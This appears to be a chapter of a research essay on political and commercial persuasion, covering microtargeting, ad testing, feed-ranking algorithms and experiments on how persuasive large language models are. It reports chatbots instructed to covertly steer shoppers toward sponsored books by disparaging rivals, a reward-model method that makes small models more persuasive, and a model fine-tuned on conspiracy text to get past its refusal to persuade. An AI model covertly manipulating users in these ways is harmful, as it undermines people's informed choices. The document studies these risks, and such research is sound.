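The results from Kalla and Broockman are hard to reconcile with the reputation of Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. In 2018 Christopher Wylie, a former employee, told the *Guardian* that the firm and its parent company had improperly taken data from Facebook and built psychological profiles of 230 million Americans, according to *Is the Use of Personality Based Psychometrics by Cambridge Analytical Psychological Science's "Nuclear Bomb" Moment?* The aim was to infer people's personalities from their online behaviour and show each person a matching message. An anxious person might see an advertisement for gun rights with a burglar at the window, while a traditional person might see one with a father teaching his son to shoot.

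Taking the data was a scandal whether or not the advertisements worked. The main evidence that such a method can work is a field experiment by Matz and colleagues on more than 3.5 million Facebook users. *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality* reports that matching advertisements to predicted personality changed what these users bought. But Facebook's own software helped decide who saw each version, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Trying a new product is also a smaller step than abandoning a party. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* estimates that matching a political message's style to the reader's personality would lead about 2.5% more people to rate it above the midpoint of a persuasiveness scale, though they might not change their vote.

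Ben Tappin and colleagues tested a more general form of targeting in 2022, in two stages described in MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. First, more than 23,000 people watched one of many video advertisements about an immigration bill or a universal basic income, or read only basic information. The researchers used the results to train a model to predict which advertisement would work best on which kind of person. Then more than 5,000 new participants saw an advertisement chosen at random, the one that had done best overall, or the one the model picked for them.

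Targeting on a single trait, such as party, was up to 70% more effective than showing everyone the best overall advertisement. The benefit varied a lot between the two policies, and it was smaller in a second experiment that simulated a different kind of campaign. Adding more traits, up to four, brought no further gain. One likely reason is that each added trait leaves fewer people in each group. Suppose 10,000 people test ten advertisements, so that 1,000 see each. Splitting them by party leaves about 500 per advertisement on each side. Splitting them by four two-way traits leaves about 60 per advertisement in each of 16 groups, too few to tell reliably which advertisement works best. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* likewise found no gain when GPT-4 tailored its messages to readers.

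Targeting may have done more to discourage people from voting than to change their minds. *Digital voter suppression ads tied to lower election turnout* (Petrova, 2026) describes research on undisclosed advertisements that discouraged voting in 2016 and were aimed heavily at particular demographic groups. People who saw the advertisements were less likely to vote than people who did not see them. However, the advertisers may have targeted people who were already less likely to vote.

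### How much testing gains a campaign

Hewitt and colleagues had a complete archive of campaigns' own tests, so nobody could have hidden the failures. Researchers rarely get such access. Swayable, a company that tests advertisements, had run 146 experiments on 617 video advertisements for Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns in 2018 and 2020. More than 500,000 people watched either one of these videos or an unrelated public service announcement, then rated how likely they were to vote for a candidate.

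The average advertisement moved ratings by 2.3 points out of 100 in 2018. In 2020 it moved them by 1.2 points in races below the presidency and 0.8 points in the presidential race. Some advertisements were more effective than others, with a standard deviation of about half the average effect, but almost nothing predicted which ones would be. Research assistants coded each video for features that scholars and consultants consider important, such as an angry tone, new facts or an ordinary person as the speaker. Of 39 comparisons across elections, only one gave a consistent, statistically significant result. "Pushy" advertisements improved opinions of the candidate in both sets of 2020 races, though they did not reliably win votes.

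Hopkins called his first chapter "How advertising laws are established". Political advertising seems to have few such laws, and what a campaign learns in one election may be useless in the next. Testing can still win votes within a single election. Hewitt and colleagues simulated a Senate campaign that pays $200 per vote for ordinary advertising, $15,000 to make each advertisement and $2.50 for each person in a test. Testing would add 1,581 votes to the 5,000 that a campaign with $1 million would otherwise win, and 15,197 to the 25,000 that a campaign with $5 million would otherwise win. The larger campaign gains proportionally more because it can afford more tests and show the winning advertisement to more people, so testing increases the advantage of having money.

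These gains depend on advertisements keeping their relative strengths outside the survey, which researchers have not tested. An advertisement that scores well after two minutes may lose its effect faster than a duller one.

The tests are also noisy. In the presidential race, about 717 people saw each advertisement, and the advertisements' true effects had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. If ratings still vary by 20 points after researchers adjust for party and other traits, each advertisement's average rating has a standard error of 0.75 points, more than twice the difference the campaign is trying to detect. The top-rated advertisement may therefore have won mostly by luck.

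### Audiences that learn the tactics

Audiences also learn how persuasion works. In the persuasion knowledge model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published in 1994, people faced with a sales pitch draw on what they know about the product, the seller and persuasion itself, including which tactics persuaders use, what the tactics are for and how to respond. Recognising a message as a tactic changes what it means to them. A traveller who reads "only two rooms left" for the first time may hurry to book, but after a dozen such messages sees an attempt to create urgency and may trust the website less. People pass this knowledge on, so a tactic that worked on one generation can stop working on the next. People can still recognise a tactic without resisting it, so the traveller may book anyway.

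In the adaptation-lag formula, persuasion knowledge is part of *k*, the share of the lag that people close each year. The model would explain why a fixed set of tricks becomes less effective over time, and it is consistent with the high advertising elasticities on the internet, where audiences have had the least time to learn. But advertisers can also target and measure better online, and elasticities alone cannot separate the two explanations.

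Warning people about a tactic seems to protect them less than experience does. In three studies, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, showed some participants a pop-up warning alongside political advertisements matched to their personality. The matched advertisements kept their persuasive advantage even with the warning. People who read such a warning learn that somebody is using a tactic, but they may still not see how it works on them, whereas someone who has met the same trick a dozen times does.

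### Why the gains did not run away

Persuaders have had a working method for improving their messages since 1923. If the gains had accumulated, a campaign that became 30% more persuasive every two-year election cycle would be about 14 times as persuasive after twenty years. The small effects in the Swayable archive make such growth very unlikely. The craft improved over the century, but its gains did not keep compounding, partly because audiences adapted and partly because many of the lessons stopped applying.

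Testing more versions also has diminishing returns. Suppose advertisements vary as much as Hewitt and colleagues estimate, their effects follow a bell curve, and a test can always identify the best. The best of five would then be about 60% more effective than the average one. The best of 20 would be about 95% more effective and the best of 100 about 130%, so making twenty times as many advertisements would only slightly more than double the gain.

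Campaigns were also limited by the need for people to write and film every version. At $15,000 each, 100 advertisements cost $1.5 million before anyone tests them. Feedback was slow and poor. David Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, told MIT News that Facebook can learn whether someone bought a widget and keep improving its targeting, but a campaign has great difficulty finding out how anyone voted.

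A language model removes most of the cost of writing advertisements but not the cost of testing them. If a campaign had a model draft 1,000 advertisements and showed each to 700 people at $2.50 per person, the test would cost $1.75 million. Cheap writing would therefore speed up improvements in persuasion much more if feedback were also cheap, as it already is for social media feeds ranked by machine learning, which get free feedback from every click.

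## Recommender systems that learn from their audience

An advertiser who runs an A/B test still has to read the result and write the next version. Social media platforms have automated most of that cycle with recommender systems, software that chooses which posts or videos each person sees and in what order. The software records how people respond and uses those records to make later choices, without anyone approving each change. The ranked feed is the closest precedent for AI among older media because people improve it by using it. However, it only gets better at holding attention, which is just one part of persuasion.

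### How a feed ranks posts

Most large platforms rank posts in roughly the same way.

1. The software gathers candidates, including posts from accounts the person follows and often posts from strangers.
2. For each post, a machine-learning model predicts the probability that this particular person will like it, reply to it, share it, report it and so on.
3. The software multiplies each probability by a weight for that action and adds up the results.
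4. It sorts the posts by score and shows the top ones.
5. It records what the person does.
6. Engineers, or an automatic process, retrain the model on these records, which makes the next predictions more accurate.

Steps 2 and 3 amount to a short formula:

score = *w*₁ × P(like) + *w*₂ × P(reply) + *w*₃ × P(share) + …

Meta's *Ranking and content* describes the first steps for Facebook, which bases its predictions on thousands of signals about each post and person. Twitter, now X, published its weights in 2023. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, writing in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, called this a first for a major platform. The first published version valued a like at half a retweet and a reply at 27 retweets, according to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *What can we learn from Twitter's open source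 algorithm*. Twitter soon replaced the list, and Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives the new weight for a reply as 13.5, with likes still at 0.5.

That one change could reorder a feed. Take two invented posts, and ignore every action except likes and replies.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score with reply weight 27 | Score with reply weight 13.5 |
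|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 40% | 1% | 0.20 + 0.27 = 0.47 | 0.20 + 0.135 = 0.335 |
| An insult aimed at a political party | 5% | 2% | 0.025 + 0.54 = 0.565 | 0.025 + 0.27 = 0.295 |

Switching from the old reply weight to the new one moves the photo ahead of the insult, although the reader's tastes and the model's predictions stay the same. The order flips at a reply weight of 17.5.

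*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, JOPR's reading of the code X published in 2026, lists about sixty predictions, with a weight of 0.5 for a like and −234 for a report. Each weight multiplies a predicted probability, not a count of what people have done. A 0.1% chance that a particular reader will report a post therefore subtracts 0.234 from its score, about as much as a 47% chance of a like adds. Some users mistakenly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes.

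A ranker has to learn about posts it would not normally pick, since it gets no feedback on a post that nobody sees. X's code can therefore lift one little-seen post by a small account to around fifteenth place in the feed.

A feed's predictions improve as data accumulates and when engineers replace the model. X's 2026 ranker uses an architecture from the language model Grok-1 and drops hand-designed features, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). But the company chooses how to weight a feed's predictions based on what it wants, which more data cannot determine.

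### Clicks, watch time and comments

YouTube's recommendations originally favoured videos that people clicked on, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2012 the company began favouring watch time instead. Suppose 10% of people click on a video called "You won't believe this" and give up after 30 seconds, while 4% click on a cookery lesson and stay for five minutes. The first video gets more clicks, but each recommendation of it produces an average of 3 seconds of viewing, against 12 for the lesson. Counting watch time made this kind of deception less profitable, though a gripping conspiracy theory can also keep people watching.

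Facebook made a comparable change in January 2018, when it began promoting what it called "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. A like earned a post 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without added text earned 5, and a reply to an event invitation earned 15, according to a CNN report carried by KVIA, a Texas television station. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* lists text comments at 15 to 30 points.

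Facebook based these weights partly on an estimate of what would keep people posting. Its researchers had run experiments in which some posts received a few more likes and others a few more comments, and used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write after each kind of feedback.

Publishers noticed which posts the new ranking favored. Jonah Peretti, the head of the media company BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that its post "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while its articles on self-care and animals struggled to reach readers. The Wall Street Journal (2021) found the complaint in internal Facebook documents and noted that BuzzFeed's business depended on going viral there. Peretti therefore had a motive to complain, but he was also well placed to see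 what had changed. Facebook defended the goal of encouraging conversation and blamed partisan divisions on history (Fox Business, *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, 2021). By September 2020, it had cut the weight of reaction emojis to between 0 and 2 points.

People produce more of whatever the system ranks highly, the model learns from the response, and the company then adjusts the weights. The press and radio had no equivalent of this loop. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* cites Facebook's history as an example of how little control engineers have over the outcome of such a loop.

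### When it pays to change what people want

The formula above is "myopic", meaning that it picks the posts this person will respond to now. Companies increasingly train recommenders to maximise engagement over weeks or months, which creates an incentive that a myopic system lacks. They often do this by reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and repeats those that lead to more reward later.

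Suppose someone enjoys hiking videos, which produce 5 units of engagement per visit. Videos of political quarrels would produce only 3 units per visit at first, but after three visits the person would develop a taste for them and they would produce 9. Over ten visits, the hiking videos produce 50 units and the quarrels produce 3 × 3 + 7 × 9 = 72. A system that maximises the ten-visit total will show the quarrels, even though nobody asked it to change the person's tastes and it may not represent tastes internally.

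Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, use "induced preference shifts" to mean changes that a recommender causes in its users' tastes. They simulated users whose tastes all began near the same point on a circle. Users engaged more with items that more closely matched their current tastes. They also became more predictable if their tastes moved to certain other parts of the circle, so a recommender could increase engagement by moving them there.

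In the simulation, Carroll and colleagues scored the same choices by users' tastes at the time, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. They treated the last as an approximation of how people would change without a recommender.

| Recommender | Current tastes | Original tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
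| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, trained on all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system scores best on the usual measure, engagement under users' current tastes. But its users ended up choosing items that matched their original tastes no better than items picked without regard to those tastes. Training on all three scores removed most of this problem but reduced engagement by about 30%. The myopic system also shifted users' tastes, though less, so myopia alone is not a full safeguard.

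Carroll and colleagues deliberately built an environment that rewards manipulation, and they say that nobody has measured how much manipulation happens on real platforms. Their result shows that the incentive exists and that a designer who looks only at engagement would miss its effects. It is not evidence that any particular feed has changed its users' preferences.

### Experiments on real feeds

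Studies of real users have produced results that seem to conflict. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) examines which tweets Twitter's ranking selects. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then answered questions about all of the tweets in random order.

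The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the unranked ones, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. The ranked tweets also left readers feeling worse about the other political side, by 0.17 standard deviations. Although the system ranked tweets by engagement, users said they wanted its political tweets less than the unranked ones.

One drawback of ranking tweets by what users say they want is that it can remove tweets from the other side. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the tweets this way, anger and partisanship fell, mostly for that reason. The tweets shown were less hostile towards the reader's own side but almost as hostile as before towards the other side. The re-sorting drew on only about twenty tweets per person, so a platform with a larger pool might do better.

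The largest experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, when their owner, now called Meta, worked with outside academics. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones for three months. The NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) gives the figures. People with the usual feed spent 73% more time on the platforms than the average American user, compared with 37% more for people with the chronological feed, so the switch cut their time by about a fifth. On Facebook, the switch also reduced uncivil posts in the feed by 43% and increased posts from untrustworthy sources by 69%. It did not significantly change polarization, political knowledge or other key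 attitudes.

Two companion experiments had similar results. Removing reshared posts from Facebook feeds cut political news by more than half and left people knowing less about the news, but did not significantly change their political attitudes. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reduced posts from politically like-minded sources from 54% to 36% of what people saw. Among 23,377 users, this had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of attitude.

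Meta could not block any of these results. According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, judged the studies rigorous but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested both switching a ranked feed off and switching it on, without the platform's help. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American users of X to keep to either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Switching the ranked feed off had no measurable effect on people's politics, as on Facebook. But people who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative on current issues. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal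 investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Across all the questions on policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the median to about the 55th percentile.

The accounts people followed help explain why turning X's ranked feed off did not undo the effect of turning it on. The ranking favoured conservative posts and political activists and showed far fewer posts from news organisations. People new to the ranked feed began following conservative activists, and those accounts would have stayed in their feeds if they had gone back to chronological order. Someone who leaves a ranked feed after years still follows accounts that the ranking helped them find.

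This may not be the whole explanation. Only 24% of participants began on the chronological feed, and they had chosen it over the default, so they may differ from other users in ways that affect how they respond. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match in age, education and other traits and got similar results, but they could not adjust for personality.

### Why the results differ

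Much of the apparent conflict comes from measuring different things. Milli and colleagues asked about people's feelings right after each tweet, which may fade within the hour. The Meta studies measured general attitudes weeks later. Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect on party loyalty or on affective polarization, which is how much people dislike the other party compared with their own. The opinions that changed in their study were about events then in the news, on which people may have had less settled views.

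Nyhan and colleagues' Facebook study could also have missed an effect slightly smaller than the one on X. It could rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, and the whole shift in attitudes on X was 0.12.

The platforms matter too, since politics made up 13.5% of Facebook participants' feeds but about half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected from X. Study length alone cannot explain the different results, because the seven-week study found an effect and the three-month studies did not. Both periods are short for people who have used a platform for a decade.

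The results may depend most on what the researchers changed. Replacing a whole ranking removes some hostile posts but adds some untrustworthy ones, and these effects may offset each other. In 2025 another team targeted hostility, using a browser extension to move posts that expressed partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down within X's feed. Gauthier and colleagues report that this influenced affective polarization, while switching the entire ranking on or off had not.

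All these experiments changed the feeds of a small share of users and left everyone else's the same, so they miss how people like Peretti change what they publish when a platform changes its weights for everybody. They also compare one ranking with another over a single period, so they cannot show whether a newer recommender influences people more than an older one. Feeds are good evidence against premise 1 if the capability in question is predicting engagement, but the evidence is missing if it is persuasion.

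### From choosing messages to writing them

A recommender selects from messages that people have already made. If nobody has written the argument that would change a particular reader's mind, the system can only promote the closest match until publishers learn from how readers respond. A chatbot can write that argument on the spot and revise it when the reader objects. Developers can also train a chatbot on feedback, including scores for how persuasive its replies are.

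Shopping assistants both choose products and write about them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The software marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so quality could not explain any preference for them. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether the system had favoured any books, and which. A participant's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed nothing.

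| What the shopper used | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

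Shoppers choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Putting sponsored books first, which is all a recommender can do, barely raised that rate, and doing it inside a chat made no significant difference. Most of the persuading chatbots' effect came from what they wrote. They gave sponsored books 67 more words than other books and praised them warmly, but praise was so common that it could not explain which conversations succeeded. The best predictors of a sponsored choice were casting doubt on rival books and describing them flatly. Outright fabrication was rare. These findings fit Linch's worry that a chatbot can steer a shopper with selective truths and no false statements, but they are only correlations, because the models chose their own tactics.

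The warning and labels did not significantly reduce the effect, much as pop-up warnings failed against political advertisements matched to personality. Labels show which books are sponsored, but not that the books listed with them received only faint praise.

Participants could also swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, and those a chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. When they learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about 5 percentage points, so most of the persuaded shoppers who had kept a book still kept it. But a cheap e-book is a low-stakes choice, and people might react differently over a mortgage or a vote.

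No chatbot in this experiment learned from its sales, and the five models did not differ significantly in how well they sold. The sponsored books were also chosen at random, whereas a real shop would first use a recommender to find the sponsored book each customer was most likely to want. Salvi and colleagues expect that such matching could make the effect stronger. A shop could then record which descriptions led to a purchase and retrain the chatbot on them, as platforms already do with clicks.

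## What makes newer AI models more persuasive

A shop that retrains its chatbot on completed sales changes the model's post-training. A developer can also increase the model's scale, and a new generation often differs from the last in both scale and post-training. Premise 3, the claim that AI capability rises with each generation, therefore depends on how much each adds to persuasion.

The experiments that compared the two versions of GPT-4o are the largest attempt to find out what makes newer models more persuasive. Between December 2024 and May 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 76,977 British adults for conversations with 19 models about 707 political issues. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers randomly varied which model each person talked to, which of eight persuasion strategies the model was instructed to use, and whether it had information about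 the person. This let them estimate the effect of each separately.

| Change to the persuader | Added persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computation | 1.59 |
| Newer post-training by the developer (the two versions of GPT-4o) | 3.50 |
| Sending the most promising of 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.32 |
| Imitating successful conversations (open models) | 0.26, which may be chance |
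| Instructions to give facts and evidence | 2.26 |
| Information about the person | 0.43 |

Open models are ones that anyone can download and modify. The 3.50 figure comes from comparing the two GPT-4o versions directly, and is slightly larger than the difference between their separate effects.

### Larger models

To isolate the effect of scale, the researchers gave open models of very different sizes the same further training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. The largest model had used about 5,000 times as much computation as the smallest. Among these models, persuasive effect rose by 1.83 points with each tenfold increase in computation. The 1.59 in the table is the same estimate for all the models together.

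Among models with their developers' own post-training, a tenfold increase in computation was associated with only 0.32 more points of persuasion (plausible range −1.18 to 1.85). That range is too wide to prove that scale has stopped mattering, but scale did not predict well which leading model was most persuasive. The computation figures below are outside estimates because the developers do not publish theirs.

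| Model | Released | Computation (GPT-4o = 1) | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, earlier version | August 2024 | 1 | 8.62 |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 12 | 9.05 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 5.5 | 10.51 |
| GPT-4o, later version | March 2025 | 1 | 11.76 |

An earlier experiment appears to show less benefit from scale. *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) measured how 25,982 adults responded to short messages that 24 models wrote about ten American political issues. It found "sharply diminishing returns" to model size. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, then among the best models available, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The leading models probably had hundreds of billions.

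But the two experiments give similar estimates of the effect's size. In the 2024 data, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of about 2.9 points. Larger models are usually trained on more text as well, and the computation needed for training is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by text. If both grow tenfold, computation grows a hundredfold. A gain of 2.9 points per hundredfold increase in computation is 1.45 points per tenfold increase, close to the later estimate of 1.59.

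The 2024 study and the later experiments differ more in what they suggest about the future. In 2024 the researchers scored each message on whether it was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the right side. Once they adjusted for this score, a model's size no longer predicted how well it persuaded, and the leading models already had perfect scores. If scale only helps models write competently, larger models should soon stop being more persuasive. The later experiments show that competence cannot be the only thing that matters in a conversation, since both versions of GPT-4o could write coherently and stay on topic. Conversations also give a persuader more to do, and GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message.

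### What ten or a hundred times more computation adds

The later experiments imply a simple formula:

persuasive effect = constant + 1.59 × log₁₀(computation)

The logarithm rises by 1 each time computation grows tenfold, so ten times the computation of the leading models of 2025 would add 1.59 points, and a hundred times would add 3.19 after rounding. A model that moved people by 10.5 points would move them by 12.1 with ten times the computation and 13.7 with a hundred times.

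Persuasiveness grows slowly with each added unit of computation. Going from 1 unit to 10 takes 9 extra units and adds 1.59 points. Going from 10 to 100 takes 90 extra units and adds the same 1.59, so each unit adds a tenth as much on average. Researchers usually plot such results on an axis that gives every tenfold increase the same width, which makes the relationship a straight line. On an ordinary axis, it would be a curve that flattens quickly.

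However, developers have been multiplying their computation each year rather than adding a fixed amount. Grok-3 took about 22 times as much computation as GPT-4, which came out 23 months earlier, according to the estimates that Hackenburg and colleagues used. If that roughly fivefold yearly increase continued, scale would add 1.59 × log₁₀(5), or about 1.1 points, every year. This is a constant *g* in the adaptation-lag formula, so people who keep learning would stay a fixed distance behind.

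Two models are weak evidence for a growth rate, and sustaining that rate would be expensive. Fivefold annual growth multiplies computation by 3,125 in five years. If developers could only double it each year, the yearly gain would fall to about half a point. The formula also comes from models of very different quality, some so small that they struggle to hold a conversation, and the gains from added computation may be smaller for the most capable models.

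Even at the fivefold pace, increasing scale would take about three years to add the 3.5 points that separate the two versions of GPT-4o. OpenAI made that gain in seven months without increasing scale.

### Training a model to persuade

OpenAI's post-training methods are secret, so outsiders cannot tell which change made the later GPT-4o more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tried two methods of their own. The simpler one was to train open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier stage of the project, but this made little or no difference.

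The method that worked relies on a reward model, a second model that scores the persuader's replies.

1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade someone, along with the person's ratings before and after.
2. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict from a conversation so far how persuasive it would turn out to be.
3. In a new conversation, the persuading model drafts 12 possible replies at every turn (20 in the last experiment).
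4. The reward model scores each draft, and the software sends only the one with the highest score.

Using a reward model to choose replies is like running an advertiser's split test, except that the model predicts the audience's response instead of measuring it. Once someone has paid for the conversations used to train it, the model can compare a dozen replies for one person in the middle of a conversation.

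As with advertisements, each extra draft helps less than the one before. On the same bell-curve assumption, the best of 12 replies is 1.63 standard deviations above the average and the best of 20 is 1.87. How much the drafts differ matters more than how many there are. The method added 2.32 points to the open models but only 0.63 to the developers' own models, which Hackenburg and colleagues suggest may be because the developers' models wrote more similar drafts.

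Using a reward model to choose its replies raised the persuasive effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the earlier GPT-4o. A model that small can run on a laptop, so a group with little money could match the persuasiveness of a recent leading model without waiting for a new generation. But the reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o, so anyone copying the method would also need a capable model to choose the replies and thousands of conversations to train it on.

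A smaller experiment got nearly the opposite result. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained another 8-billion-parameter Llama model in three stages. They began with text from conspiracy websites, because the model otherwise refused requests to be persuasive. They then trained it to imitate persuasive arguments. Finally, they used preference optimisation, which shows a model two arguments for the same claim and makes it more likely to write the one that persuaded readers more. The 835 American participants read either neutral texts or texts by GPT-4 or one of the trained models, on ten political issues.

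Average attitude change on the rating scale rose from 0.103 after the conspiracy stage to 0.178 after the model learned to imitate arguments. Preference optimisation, in which the model learns from comparisons, raised it only to 0.185, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

Different starting points probably explain much of the disagreement about imitation. A model that has just learned to write like a conspiracy website can improve a lot from good examples, whereas the open models in the 2025 experiments had already learned to hold ordinary conversations. Preference optimisation also used the same collection of arguments as the stage before it, so it may have added little. Oddly, GPT-4 changed people's views no more than the neutral text did in this experiment, even with instructions to persuade and a profile of each reader. Most other studies have found GPT-4 persuasive, so this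 experiment's ranking of models deserves little weight.

### More facts

Instructions can change a model's persuasiveness without any training. In the 2025 experiments, the best of the eight strategies was to instruct the model to present many facts and pieces of evidence. This had an effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some strategies with a good reputation among campaigners did worse than the plain instruction, including deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out a person's views at length.

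Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of this persuasiveness to information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes, whether or not they are true. Across the eight strategies, each extra claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The later version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts and fewer than 10 otherwise. Density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effects across all conditions, and 75% among the developers' own models. Accuracy tended to fall as density rose.

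Their figures also show that density explains only part of the gain. The reward model made the open models 2.32 points more persuasive but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points. The rest presumably came from other differences between the drafts, such as which claims they made or how well they answered the person's last message.

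In 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reduced the amount of information directly by limiting a model to the message length and writing speed of human debaters. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. At 0.30 points per claim, losing 25 claims should have reduced the effect by 7.5 points, so the later claims in a long conversation may add less than the first ones. The limits changed more than the amount of information, but people's ratings support the explanation that the model persuaded less because it gave them less information. Ratings for strength of argument and for how much people had learned each fell by about 12 points, while ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood fell by only about half as much.

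However, the same fact-heavy instruction does not help every model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, used it to test seven models on 19,145 people with two American policy questions. They measured how many more people per hundred ended up on the chatbot's side than in a control group, which is a different measure from the persuasive effect.

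Claude Sonnet 4.5 persuaded 20.3% of people with the fact-heavy instruction, compared with 17.4% with a plain one. But the fact-heavy instruction lowered GPT-5's rate from 20.4% to 11.0%. Chen and colleagues also had a model rate the tactics in 4,790 conversations, and found that heavier use of sources and numbers was not associated with greater attitude change.

These ratings measured how prominent the evidence was, not the number of claims, so they do not refute the link with density. Urging people to act, for example by signing a petition, was the tactic most strongly correlated with attitude change. GPT-5 did this unusually often when given the plain instruction. That may be why it did so well, but a chatbot may also suggest a petition because the person already seems convinced.

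### Personal information

Tailoring arguments to each individual added little to AI's persuasiveness in the 2025 experiments, though it is what many people worry about most. Hackenburg and colleagues tried putting the person's views in the model's instructions, training models on conversations that included personal details, and giving such details to the reward model. The details included age, gender, education, ideology and party. The average gain was 0.43 points, and no method added more than 1 point.

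One likely reason is that a conversation is already personal. Someone who opposes a new tax because it would hurt small shops will probably say so, and the chatbot can answer that objection without a profile of that person.

Dalmiere and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 with personal data had 81% higher odds of persuading people than a human without it. That figure combines the effect of the data with the effect of using GPT-4 instead of a human, so it does not show that personalisation alone is powerful.

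A form also records only what people are willing to disclose. A model that could infer what they were hiding, such as a debt or a private doubt about their party, might have more to use in persuading them. In December 2026 AISI reviewed two years of its research on how AI influences people, including a comparison of how well 35 models released from 2024 to 2026 infer what people conceal. This skill may contribute to persuasion, but a model could correctly guess that someone is in debt and still have no better argument about taxes. Improvement at guessing would therefore not by itself establish premise 3.

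### Whether each generation is more persuasive

In the 2025 experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 persuaded better than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and a version of GPT-4o released after GPT-4.5 persuaded better still. But xAI's Grok-3, which came out in the same month as GPT-4.5 and probably used more than twice as much computation, barely beat the August 2024 GPT-4o. Among these models, a newer one was reliably more persuasive than an older one only when both came from the same developer.

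Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive. They base this partly on a comparison with a previous study, in which an older model, Claude 3.5, only matched campaign advertisements, while the newer models beat them. They ran one experiment in August 2025 and another in November with newer models from three of the four developers, but did not test the old and new versions side by side. Both experiments included Grok 4, so it can serve as a rough baseline. The table gives each model's lead over Grok 4 on the minimum wage question, in people won over per hundred.

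| Developer | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4: +3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5: +6.0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: −1.0 | GPT-5: +3.8 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: +1.4 | Gemini 3: +2.9 |

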